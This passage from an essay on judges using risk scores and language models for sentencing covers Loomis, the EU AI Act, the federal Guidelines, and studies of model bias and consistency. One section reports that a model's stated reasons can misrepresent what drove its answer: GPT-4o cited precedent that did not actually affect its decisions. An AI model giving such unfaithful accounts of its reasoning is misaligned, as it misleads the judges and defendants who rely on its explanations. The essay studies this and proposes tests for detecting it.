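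A wrong input doesn't show that the judge's own estimate is right. If the system counted a robbery that the burglar didn't commit, the 60% is unreliable, but the corrected figure might be 55% or 30%. The best response is to correct the record and run the system again. The judge has to fall back on the judge's own estimate of 35%, or on a simpler tool, only if that is impossible.

The same goes for many facts that the system never received. Elga imagines someone who trusts a weather forecaster's judgement but has been secretly seeding the clouds. The forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%. The person should ask what the forecast would be if the forecaster knew about the seeding, rather than adopt the 5% figure or ignore the forecaster. Elga writes this revised forecast as P′(H | X), where P′ is the forecaster's probabilities, H is rain and X is the extra information.

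A judge can put that into practice if the system accepts new information. If the employer's letter arrives late, for example, the judge could add it to the file, and the estimate might fall from 60% to 57%. Unless the judge has reason to think the system handles such letters badly, he or she should accept 57%, even if the letter seemed to justify a larger drop. For a broken leg in Meehl's sense, the system may have no relevant data, in which case the judge has to make the adjustment alone.

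A judge has reason to reject a recommendation that relies on a forbidden factor, even if that factor makes the forecast more accurate. Removing the factor from the inputs may not solve the problem, because other inputs can stand in for it, as employment and earlier imprisonment partly did for race in Virginia. The judge can't detect this from one case and has to rely on other people's tests of the whole system.

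It is often easiest to check whether the output measures what the judge needs to know. Thomsen notes that developers commonly measure reoffending by new arrests. If police arrest members of one group more readily than others for the same behaviour, the system will overestimate that group's risk of committing crimes, even if it predicts arrests perfectly. Pruss (2021), in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, goes further and argues that basing sentences on facts unrelated to past crimes, such as social background, presupposes that the purpose of punishment is to control crime. That is true if the score dictates the sentence. But a judge who first decides what range of sentences the burglary deserves, and uses the score only to choose within that range, has not accepted that crime control is the whole purpose.

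None of these grounds requires the judge to understand how the system calculates its recommendation, but nearly all of them require good documentation. A judge could therefore be better placed to assess advice from a complex system whose developers publish its inputs, training data and test results than advice from a six-input formula whose owner keeps those things secret.

### When a software fault made the scores wrong

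An accident in Pennsylvania showed that people can resist some wrong scores without seeing how the system produces them. In August 2016, Allegheny County gave a tool that scored risk from 1 to 20 to its child-welfare hotline workers, who decide which calls to investigate. If the predicted risk that the child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool flagged the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool incorrect information, often by returning zeros from its database, so workers had seen some wrong scores.

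In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers sent 66% of all flagged calls for investigation, but only 57% of those that the tool should not have flagged. They more strongly resisted scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise.

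Later outcomes suggest that many of those choices were sensible. Among the investigated calls in that score range, the agency accepted for services more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others. When the correct score warranted a flag, workers investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low.

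Before the tool arrived, the workers investigated 58% of the calls it would have flagged. Afterwards they investigated 71%, so they had not simply rejected the tool. They seem to have avoided both automation bias and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when its record is better than one's own.

Nobody had to spot the fault for this to happen, because the workers could hear the call and look up the family's records. A serious case still looked serious to them when its score was too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers had this access and had learned the job without the tool. But the protection was incomplete. Workers still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged calls, and below the highest scores they showed no clear tendency to resist overestimates.

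The study provides some support for rejecting an output based on a wrong input, provided the judge can read the original records. If the system and the judge both receive a probation officer's mistaken summary, the judge has no independent information that could reveal the mistake. A judge who started work after the tool came into use may also be worse at reading a file without it.

It gives much less support for rejecting a forecast that rests on correct information. The workers did well where the tool had lost information that they still had, which doesn't show that they would weigh the same facts better than the tool. They were also deciding whether to investigate, which would soon reveal more about the family. A judge deciding whether to imprison someone may never learn whether the forecast was right.

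De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of sentencing in Maryland, where people had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. They may have noticed only the errors that made recommendations too high, or they may just as easily have noticed no errors and preferred lower sentences.

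### Must the judge own the reasons?

A judge with excellent grounds for trusting a system may still lack the kind of reasons an offender could expect to hear. The philosopher Isaac Taylor makes this objection by comparing two imaginary judges. Judge Judy considers each case and chooses the sentence herself, while Judge Joe always adopts the recommendation of an algorithm that performs exactly as well as she does. Their sentences are equally good, so anything wrong with Joe's practice must lie in how he reaches his.

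Taylor argues that sentencing condemns the crime as well as fixing the punishment. When Judy gives one burglar 20 months and another 12, the difference expresses her view that the first burglary was worse. Joe, who defers to the algorithm, has no such view to express. He is responsible for his policy of deferring, and perhaps people could blame him if he chose a bad algorithm, but he could not answer for the individual sentences as his own.

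Taylor thinks that not only judges but also officials who design a sentencing algorithm could supply the condemnation, if those officials act on the community's behalf and really control what the algorithm recommends. A private company free to design the algorithm as it liked would not meet this condition. Officials might not meet it either if the system learned its own weights, because nobody would have chosen those weights.

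Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson base a related objection on democracy. Frank Pasquale's 2019 Jotwell review of their article quotes their principle that people who exercise judgment should be "vulnerable, reciprocally, to its processes and effects". A human judge, unlike a machine, could one day be in the burglar's position. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this reciprocity has value even if it makes decisions no more accurate. A judge who signs whatever the system recommends formally satisfies the principle, but if the point is that the person deciding should feel the gravity of the decision, signing is not enough.

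These objections are stronger against deferring to an algorithm about the sentence than about a forecast. Judges already accept laboratory results that they could not reproduce, and they are still regarded as the ones who decide the sentence. A judge can accept a forecast of 60% risk because the tool's past forecasts have been accurate, and still decide what the burglary deserves and how much the risk should matter. In the example, the court's own rule makes the forecast decisive, so the court has to be able to defend that rule.

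An example from Lackey suggests how much the judge must be able to explain. An oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a colleague's one-line diagnosis. The diagnosis is correct and the oncologist knows it, but Lackey thinks she is a poor source for such news because she can't answer a single question about it. A judge who could tell the burglar only that the computer's figure was 60% would be in the same position. A judge who could explain which facts the system used, how often it had been right about similar people, and why none of the reasons for rejecting its advice applied would give the burglar's lawyer something to challenge.

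Vincent Chiao replies to demands for transparency that human judges are opaque too. Thomsen agrees, noting that people find it hard to observe how they reach their own decisions and often give inaccurate reasons for them. Pruss describes an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges invented cases. Legally irrelevant facts that made the defendant more or less appealing predicted the rulings better than precedent did, but the judges' written reasons mentioned only legal principles.

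If Judge Judy is like these judges, her stated reasons may not be the ones that led to her decision, and she differs less from Joe. But her stated reasons are still useful. If she says that she gave 20 months because the family was asleep upstairs, the burglar can show that the house was empty, an appeal court can decide whether the point justifies the increase, and the next defendant can insist that she apply the same reasoning to his case. An unexplained output gives them nothing comparable to dispute. The opacity of human judges is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks that only machines' reasoning is hidden, but a weaker reply to Taylor.

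A court may also have to choose between an accurate system that nobody can follow and a less accurate one that people can understand. Ryberg and Thomas Søbirk Petersen have examined whether this conflict is always a moral dilemma. There is no dilemma if transparency matters only as a way to find and correct errors, because the more accurate system already makes fewer of them. But if a defendant has a claim to understand why he is going to prison, he loses something even when the forecast is right, and the court must decide how much extra accuracy would justify that loss. With existing tools, courts may seldom face this choice, since Wang and colleagues found that models simple enough to follow predicted reoffending about as well as opaque ones.

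## Does it matter if the system is a language model that gives reasons?

A language model can give the judge reasons as well as a number. After reading the burglar's file, it might put his risk of reoffending at 60%, recommend prison, and add two pages of reasons: he broke in at night, his two thefts came within a year of each other, and he found work only after his arrest. The judge can check each of these reasons. If the police report puts the break-in at two in the afternoon, the judge has found a mistake that he couldn't have found from the 60% alone.

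The reasons a language model gives may still not be what produced its answer. The model might have given the same 60% risk of reoffending if the burglary had happened in the afternoon, or 45% if the man had a different name. The reasons also don't explain why the figure is 60% rather than 45%, and a court that reserves prison for burglars who are more likely than not to reoffend needs to know which figure is right.

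It doesn't always matter whether the reasons a language model states are the ones that produced its recommendation. A defence lawyer's argument can be sound even if the lawyer doesn't believe it, and a judge who checks the model's argument and finds it convincing can accept the conclusion on that basis alone. It does matter when the judge is relying on the model to have weighed a long file properly, because the judge will then take the stated reasons as a description of that weighing, and the description may be false.

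### Models that follow the law more closely than judges

*Judge AI* gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, a test that 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had already taken. The case was an appeal by a senior officer convicted of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. The legal question was whether he was guilty only if he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Some participants received a precedent that did not require this, which supported the conviction, and others received one that did. In some versions of the case, the defendant was remorseful and had worked for reconciliation after the war, while in others he was unrepentant and ridiculed the tribunal.

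When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 91% of the students and 40% of the judges. But GPT-4o also upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time when the precedent favoured reversal, which suggests a general leaning towards upholding lower courts.

GPT-4o also worked from its own summaries of the trial judgments, which averaged about 164,000 words, more than it could process at once. Newer models can process more text, but a judge should still ask whether a system was given the documents or a summary of them, since a fact left out of the summary can't affect the answer.

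*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026) reports that GPT-5 did better on a more ordinary question. A passenger badly hurt in a car accident was owed $750,000 for pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life. Kansas capped such awards at $250,000 and Nebraska did not, so the court had to decide which state's law applied. A Wyoming court would follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court would follow a flexible standard and apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. *Silicon Formalism* takes this to mean the state where both people lived.

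In all 200 runs, GPT-5 gave the answer that the test's designers counted as correct. The 61 federal judges who had taken the same test did so 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

The gap is less dramatic than it looks because about four in five of the judges were given the South Dakota version. Averaged across versions of the facts, judges chose the designated answer about 77% of the time under the Wyoming rule and 45% under the South Dakota standard. Posner and Saran doubt that all the departures under the standard were mistakes, since its text lets a court consider where the injury happened and other connections. Many judges also seem to have disliked the cap. Only 31% applied it, although it was the designated answer in 46% of cases. Some legal scholars would call that lawless, while others would say that judges should use whatever room the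 law leaves to avoid an unjust result.

### Why this may not carry over to sentencing

The choice between Kansas and Nebraska has two possible answers, and the designers decided in advance which was correct. If a burglary deserves 12 to 24 months, no rule makes 16 months the correct sentence. Sentencing is closer to the South Dakota standard than to the Wyoming rule, and the disagreement about whether there was a single right answer arose under the standard. A model that returns the same result every time in such a case removes noise, but it may also turn a flexible standard into a fixed rule that no legislature or court adopted.

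*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. In the cases used, applying a legal rule conflicted with doing justice in the particular situation. People balanced the two, while the models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when instructed to do justice.

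A sentencing judge usually has to keep to the legal range while also noticing, for example, that a burglar was nursing a dying parent. If the models behave the same way at sentencing, a single line in the instructions could decide whether the recommendation takes the parent into account. The judge may never see that line, because whoever set up the system wrote it.

Tests of how language models sentence have mostly measured consistency. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and found that the models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. Its abstract suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges. Two cases are too few to support that claim, particularly when accuracy means only closeness to the judges' average, the modest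 test mentioned earlier.

The models in *Comparing AI and Human judges* also agreed closely with one another on real cases. But models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who reasoned separately. A judge who doubts one model's recommendation and asks a second model could therefore give too much weight to a matching answer.

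### Sentences that change with irrelevant facts

Consistency between runs doesn't guarantee that a model treats different defendants alike. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out cases where the law makes the changed fact relevant, such as occupation in a bribery case. They then tested 16 models on the resulting 177,100 versions.

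The study found inconsistency and bias across the models, with the clearest biases on demographic facts. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer. Models whose sentences were closer to real courts' sentences tended to be more biased, perhaps because they had learned both the courts' sentencing levels and the courts' biases.

An accuracy check can miss this kind of bias. In an invented example from Hu and colleagues, the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, but a model gives men 100 months and women 200. The model is off by 50 months for both, so comparing its accuracy by sex would show no difference.

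A judge who tries to correct for a model's bias by guessing its direction can make it worse, because the direction can be surprising. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, a study of 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models, the recommended sentences were longer on average for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants. The gap was concentrated in cases where the context made sexual orientation prominent, and changing the prompt reduced it but did not remove it.

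*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) compared five language models with published results for people. One test concerned the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of people's character because someone has harmed them. People rated a student's character about 0.5 points higher on a nine-point scale when a classmate had broken her iPad. The models rated it 0.5 to 1.9 points higher.

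Other tests measured the halo effect, in which one impressive trait affects how everything else is judged. In earlier research, people gave high-status defendants sentences about eight months longer. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor about a year more than a receptionist for the same embezzlement. With the two ChatGPT models and Gemini, the gap between the two defendants' sentences was about three months or less, in no consistent direction. Claude gave no usable sentence. An expert witness's prestigious university also swayed the models less than it swayed people.

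Liu averaged only about ten answers per prompt, so the small differences may be due to chance. The spread of individual answers is more worrying for a court, because a judge who asks once gets only one of them, with a confident explanation attached. When the models rated how likely a death sentence was in the case with the expert witness, their ratings ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10.

### Llama 3 and the Dane County bail cases

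Only one of these comparisons, from the Dane County bail trial, uses records of what defendants did afterwards. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked what would have happened if Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, had made the decisions. It would have demanded unnecessary cash bail more often than the county's official did, both overall and in every group they examined. It was not significantly better or worse at avoiding releases that ended in a new offence.

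Llama 3 is now more than two and a half years old, which is one reason to be careful with this result. Another is that the prompt, published in Ben-Michael and colleagues' preprint, contained only 12 characteristics of each person. It did not include the police officer's account of the incident or the lawyers' arguments, both of which the official had. The comparison therefore can't show how a language model performs with the whole file, and using all of that information is supposed to be its advantage.

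The prompt also included an instruction to choose cash bail if the risks were "too high", but it gave no threshold. A model that ranked defendants well by risk but used a low threshold would look bad in this test, as the county's own recommendations did. Even so, the official would have been right to distrust a system that had to guess how much risk the court would accept.

### Whether the stated reasons moved the answer

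The Dane County prompt required a 0 or a 1, followed by a detailed explanation. A language model produces text in order, so the explanation can't have influenced the decision. A model that writes its reasoning first can use it to reach the answer, but the written reasoning may still leave out something that affected it.

One way to test whether a model's stated reason affects its answer is to change the fact it cites and see whether the answer changes. GPT-5 passes this test in the car accident case. In the South Dakota opinion that Posner and Saran reproduce, GPT-5 relies on where the two people lived, and across the experiment its answer switched whenever the researchers switched that fact. The opinion doesn't mention the parties' personal merits, which is consistent with GPT-5's lack of response to sympathy.

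*Judge AI* reports that GPT-4o did worse when told that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. Its decisions still didn't depend on whether the defendant was sympathetic, and they stopped depending on the precedent, yet 89% of its opinions cited precedent. A judge who read one of those opinions could reasonably have believed that the precedent had decided the case, when the opposite precedent would have made little or no difference.

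Citing a precedent is not quite claiming that it was decisive, and the researchers counted mentions, not how much weight an opinion gave them. Still, the result is a clear warning against reading a model's reasons as a record of what produced its decision. That result comes from one older model under an unusual instruction, and the GPT-5 result suggests that the problem may be smaller where a newer model has a definite rule to apply. Neither experiment tested the reasons a model gives for the length of a sentence.

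Asking for reasons may also discipline a model less than it disciplines a person. Katz and Zamir found that requiring reasons had little effect on the models' responses, in contrast to its effect on people's. This could be because the models were already doing the same reasoning without writing it down, or because they wrote reasons to suit answers they would have given anyway.

Human judges don't set a high standard for explaining their decisions. In the war-crimes test described earlier, the judges' written reasons left out the irrelevant facts that swayed them. Three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose, probably by mistake. GPT-4o never did this in its original 100 runs. That makes its opinions more coherent, but a fluent writer can produce a coherent opinion for a decision reached on other grounds.

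One advantage of a model over a colleague is that a court can run the same case again with one fact changed. If the opinion relies on the burglary happening at night, the court's technical staff could change the time to the afternoon and run each version 20 times, because single answers vary. If the average risk estimate stays at 60%, the time of day had little effect on it. They could also change the burglar's name to see whether it affects the estimate, since the opinion would never give the name as a reason.

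Posner and Saran discuss the concern that changing one detail in this test can lead a model to fill in others differently. If a judge changes the time of a burglary to the afternoon, for instance, the model might also treat the house as empty, so the change in its answer would reflect both facts. A judge who reran the case alone might also be tempted to stop at the first answer they liked.

### Better decisions or just more agreement

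None of these experiments gave judges a model's opinion before they decided, so the results can't show whether reasons help judges reject bad advice. In the experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, described earlier, people who engaged with an AI system's reasoning did better than people who simply followed its advice. That doesn't settle whether giving reasons leads more people to engage with them or just to agree.

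More agreement with the system can look like an improvement even if the judge has learned nothing from the reasons. The table shows how many of 1,000 decisions would be right, depending on how often the judge gives way in a disagreement. As before, the judge is right in 65% of cases and makes mistakes independently of the system's.

| When the judge gives way | System right in 70% of cases | System right in 60% of cases |
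|---|---|---|
| In half of all disagreements | 675 | 625 |
| In 80% of all disagreements | 690 | 610 |
| In 80% of those where the system is right, and half of the others | 749 | 688 |

Suppose a system's reasons persuade a judge to give way in 80% of disagreements instead of 50%, whether or not the system is right. Decisions will improve if the system is more accurate than the judge and get worse if it is less accurate. The judge could get the same improvement without reasons by following the more accurate system's number more often. Reasons improve on the number alone only if they make the judge more likely to accept good advice than bad. An experiment that reports only how often people agreed with the system can't show whether they do.

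A well-written opinion may not have that effect in sentencing. In the car accident case, one judge wrote a sensible opinion for applying Kansas law under the South Dakota standard, while GPT-5 wrote a sensible one for applying Nebraska law with the same accident location. Where the law leaves latitude, there are good arguments on both sides. A judge can guard against being swayed by one well-written argument by asking the model for its best case for probation as well as for prison. If both are equally convincing, the quality of the writing is no reason to choose either.

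*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest field trial of judges using a language model. The trial randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received JudgeGPT and only a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Judges used JudgeGPT mainly for legal research and drafting, and the trial did not test sentencing advice.

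Districts with a typical share of judges who had both the assistant and the specific training resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly. The training moved judges towards tasks such as improving and summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to check. The low appeal rate is reassuring but a poor measure of over-reliance, because a defendant who doesn't know that a model shaped the ruling can't appeal on that ground. The trial suggests that courts can benefit from language models without using them to recommend outcomes.

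### Which grounds for departing become easier to use

Written reasons help most when an input was wrong. If the opinion refers to a robbery that the burglar didn't commit, he or his lawyer can say so at the hearing. But if the model took the robbery into account without mentioning it, they won't see the mistake in the reasons, and the recommendation will look sounder than it is.

The model's reasons help somewhat less when a fact is missing. If its opinion never mentions the employer's letter, the judge has grounds to check whether the model received it and, if it didn't, to add the letter and run the case again. But the model may have read the letter and given it no weight, and it may recommend the same sentence whether its opinion praises the letter or omits it.

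Reasons make it easier for a judge to recognise disagreements about the purpose of punishment. If the model recommends 20 months because burglaries are common in the town and the court should deter others, a judge who thinks the crime deserves 14 months can see that the dispute is about deterrence, which the judge couldn't have learned from Virginia's tick in a box. The judge can reject the argument without showing that the forecast was wrong or knowing whether deterrence actually affected the recommendation, because an argument the judge rejects can't justify the extra six months.

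A language model's reasons don't make forbidden factors easier to detect. The model is unlikely to write that it added three months because of the burglar's ethnicity, and two pages about the seriousness of the offence may reassure a judge who would have been suspicious of a number without an explanation. The judge still has to rely on tests like those of Hu and colleagues.

With a language model, it is also harder to tell whether a case is unlike the ones the system learned from. The developers of a points table can list the defendants whose records they used. A general language model learned from a vast amount of text, and it writes just as fluently when that text did not prepare it for the question. GPT-4.1, another of the models that Posner and Saran tested, always chose the state where both people lived, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one. A court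 that had tested it only on South Dakota cases would have found no errors.

A model's good record may not carry over to its next version either. On the same test, GPT-4o gave the designated answer 90% of the time, the later GPT-4.1 50%, and GPT-5 100%. A judge who has learned to trust one version's recommendations therefore needs to know when the supplier replaces it and whether anyone has tested the new version on sentencing.

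## What does the law ask of a judge who follows or departs?

Before following a recommendation or departing from it, even for a good reason, a judge needs to know whether the law allows it and who is entitled to an explanation. Wisconsin guards against relying too much on risk scores by requiring a judge who uses one to give other reasons that support the sentence without it. In Chinese courts that use deviation alerts, a judge whose draft ruling differs from earlier ones must justify the difference to the court's leaders, which guards against departing too much.

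### What Wisconsin allowed and forbade

The best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

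On appeal, Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's formula because its developer kept it secret, that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. No justice agreed that these points made the sentence unlawful, but the court limited how judges may use such scores.

A Wisconsin judge may use a COMPAS score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can be safely supervised in the community, and to set conditions such as drug testing. The judge may not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and the score may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe.

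These rules are hard to reconcile. A judge who keeps a burglar out of prison because of his low score has used the score to decide whether to imprison him. The court may have meant that judges can use a score only to keep someone out of prison, although it never said so. Virginia's experience suggests that judges would struggle to apply that rule. A tick on Virginia's cover sheet could only recommend leniency, yet judges became harsher towards people without a tick.

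The ban on using scores to set severity is stricter than limiting retributivism, which lets the risk of reoffending decide where in the deserved range a sentence falls. In Wisconsin, a judge may still give a burglar a longer sentence within that range because of his two earlier thefts, since protecting the public is a lawful aim of sentencing, but not because of a score that counts the same thefts. The ban protects defendants from a bad tool and from the philosophy anchoring that worries Donohue, but if the tool is good, the ban leaves the forecasting to the judge's less consistent impression.

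### Reasons that stand without the score

The Wisconsin Supreme Court also requires judges to explain which other factors "independently support the sentence imposed". The court upheld Loomis's sentence largely because the trial judge later said it would have been "exactly the same" if nobody had mentioned COMPAS.

The judge may have been right, but people are unreliable at reporting what influenced them, and he was answering a challenge to his own sentence. The requirement is also easy to meet, because almost any defendant with a high score has a long record that the judge can cite.

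If a score may never be decisive, it can't help in close cases, where a judge most needs help. When the other factors leave a judge evenly balanced between prison and probation, any further fact that tips the balance is decisive. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. She defined considering as weighing the score with other factors, which doesn't settle whether the score may change the result.

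Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the outcome, would have set a more useful requirement, that judges discuss the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. This duty would apply whether a judge accepted or discounted a high score, so it would not favour either choice. She also admitted that the justices had not understood COMPAS. They had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked but got few answers, and the court had refused to let the developer file a brief.

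The court did not impose her requirement. It chose written warnings, which must accompany any COMPAS assessment that a sentencing judge receives:

- The developer has refused to disclose how the tool weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
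- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study in Wisconsin.
- The developer designed the tool for corrections officials, not for sentencing.

The warning about local validation gives a judge a good second-order reason for caution, because a tool tested elsewhere may fit local defendants badly. The court said that officials should remove or revise this warning once a local validation study was complete. The warning about group data is less helpful, because every forecast about a person, including the judge's own, draws on what similar people have done. Reliance on group data therefore can't be a reason to prefer the judge's forecast. The warnings give no guidance on how far to adjust a score, and a judge who reads the same page in every case may stop noticing it.

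The court was more encouraging about departures. It cited guidance in which the state's corrections department predicts that staff will disagree with a risk assessment in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool can't detect. The court expected judges to use similar discretion but didn't make 10% a limit. For comparison, the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city departed in 18% of cases and the Dane County official in 24%.

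Loomis had some opportunity to correct his score. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times, and he could have disputed any that were wrong. The court thought this was enough, but a defendant who can't see how COMPAS weights the answers can't tell whether correcting one would change the score. Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the test for scientific evidence at a trial. The court did not decide whether it would, because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing.

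Other American states have different rules, according to the opinion. Kentucky requires sentencing judges to consider risk assessment results. Indiana's supreme court allowed judges to use scores in deciding how an offender will serve a sentence, but not in setting its total length.

### Europe's rules on oversight

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, deals with the same danger mostly by regulating the AI system. It classes a system as high-risk if it is meant for courts to use in researching or interpreting facts and law, or in applying the law to a case. A program that recommends sentences to judges would very probably qualify.

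Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision based on such a system can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Neither article requires a judge to justify ignoring the system, and the Act's preamble states that the final decision must remain a human one.

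A right to disregard an output is of little help to a judge who doesn't know when to use it. The duty to explain a system's limits is therefore more valuable, because it could provide the documentation that most good grounds for departing depend on, such as a record of whom the training data covered.

The EU AI Act may not cover the simplest tools, such as a short points table, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Such a table could be excluded even if it affects sentences as much as a machine-learning system would. The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

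### The federal Guidelines and the price of leaving the range

American federal judges have worked with recommended sentences since 1987, though no computer makes the recommendation. A judge uses the Sentencing Guidelines to combine the seriousness of the offence with the offender's criminal history into a range in months. The range was mandatory, with limited exceptions, until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker* in 2005.

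Under the mandatory Guidelines, a judge could raise the maximum sentence by finding a fact that no jury had considered, such as a larger quantity of drugs. In *Booker*, the Supreme Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial and, to remedy the violation, made the Guidelines advisory. A law that made an algorithm's recommendations binding would probably face the same objection if the algorithm could raise the maximum sentence because of facts such as unemployment. The constitutional rule makes an exception for previous convictions.

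Judges must still calculate the range, and they must explain more when they sentence outside it. Federal law requires a judge to state in open court the reasons for any sentence. If the sentence is outside the range, the judge must also give the specific reason in writing. For a sentence inside the range, the judge must explain the choice of a particular point only if the range spans more than 24 months.

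Appeal courts also review the two kinds of sentence differently. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court allowed them to presume that a sentence within the guideline range is reasonable. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), it told them not to presume that a sentence outside the range is unreasonable, and it rejected a rule that only extraordinary circumstances could justify such a sentence. But it added that a large departure needs a stronger justification than a small one. This resembles the earlier arithmetic about hunches, in which moving a little way from the recommendation was usually safer than moving all the way to the hunch.

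A federal judge may also depart because they disagree with a policy in the Guidelines. In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a judge could give a shorter sentence because the Guidelines punished crack cocaine far more severely than powder cocaine. That reason applies to every crack case, not just to an unusual defendant. Because the judge has to state it, other judges and the commission that writes the Guidelines can respond to it. Virginia's judges didn't have to explain why they spared young offenders, so they left no comparable record.

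The Supreme Court has also recognised that non-binding advice can influence sentences. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), a man's recommended range had risen from 30–37 months when he committed his crime to 70–87 months when the court sentenced him. The Supreme Court held that using the newer range violated the ban on increasing punishment retroactively, even though the judge had been free to sentence outside it, because the range still steers most sentences. That is hard to reconcile with the confidence in *Loomis* that a judge can consider a score without depending on it.

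### What changed in 2025

Federal law used to distinguish two kinds of sentence outside the Guidelines range. A "departure" relied on a ground listed in the Guidelines, while a "variance" relied on the broader purposes of sentencing set by Congress. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025), departures had declined for two decades as judges turned to variances. The commission removed the step requiring judges to consider departures, effective 1 November 2025.

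Judges can still sentence outside the range. They now calculate it and then choose a sentence in light of Congress's purposes, without first working through a list of approved exceptions. This change makes departing simpler, but it also removes a shared vocabulary that helped people compare judges' reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) still calls the Guidelines the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence.

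The share of sentences within the range rose from 41.9% in fiscal year 2022 to 51.5% in fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. It was 59.1% in the commission's preliminary figures for October 2025 to March 2026 (*Quarterly Data Report*, 2026).

Much of the latest rise comes from a change in counting. Under federal early disposition programmes, some defendants, mostly in immigration cases, get a lower sentence for pleading guilty quickly. The Guidelines used to treat this discount as a departure and now build it into the range. Sentences that include the discount and fall within the new range made up 5.0% of all cases. Without them, the latest share would be 54.1%.

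How often judges stay within the range also varies widely by crime. They did so in 82.5% of immigration cases, which were two-fifths of the total, but in only 31.9% of drug trafficking cases. Without immigration cases, the national share falls to 43%. Judges in the western district of New York stayed within the range 56.0% of the time, compared with 21.4% in the eastern district, which includes Brooklyn. Some of this gap must reflect the districts' different mixes of cases, but a defendant might reasonably ask how much of it is noise.

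Some sentences outside the range don't reflect a judge's disagreement with it. In about two in five of them, the judge granted a prosecution request for a lower sentence, either because the defendant had helped prosecutors or for another reason. Where there was another reason and the commission had details of the plea, more than a third of cases involved a binding agreement that fixed the terms if the judge accepted it. Judges went below the range without a prosecution request in 17.9% of all cases and above it in 4.4%. The median increase above the range was nine months.

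Twenty years after *Booker*, federal judges often sentence outside the guideline range, even though they must explain why each time. This suggests that a duty to give reasons need not make advice binding. It doesn't show that the departures are good, because neither the guideline range nor an algorithm's output is a measure of the correct sentence.

### Reasons owed to superiors in China

China's formal position is close to Europe's. In a 2022 policy statement, the Supreme People's Court said that AI may only assist judges, who must make the decisions and bear responsibility for them.

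In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo draws on fieldwork and court documents to describe a different practice. Judges must search for similar cases before ruling, and the software flags differences between those cases and the judge's decision. Officials inside the court system often decide what counts as similar. Other software alerts the judge if a draft judgment diverges from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and some platforms propose a correction. The judge must then justify the deviation to the court's leaders before going ahead.

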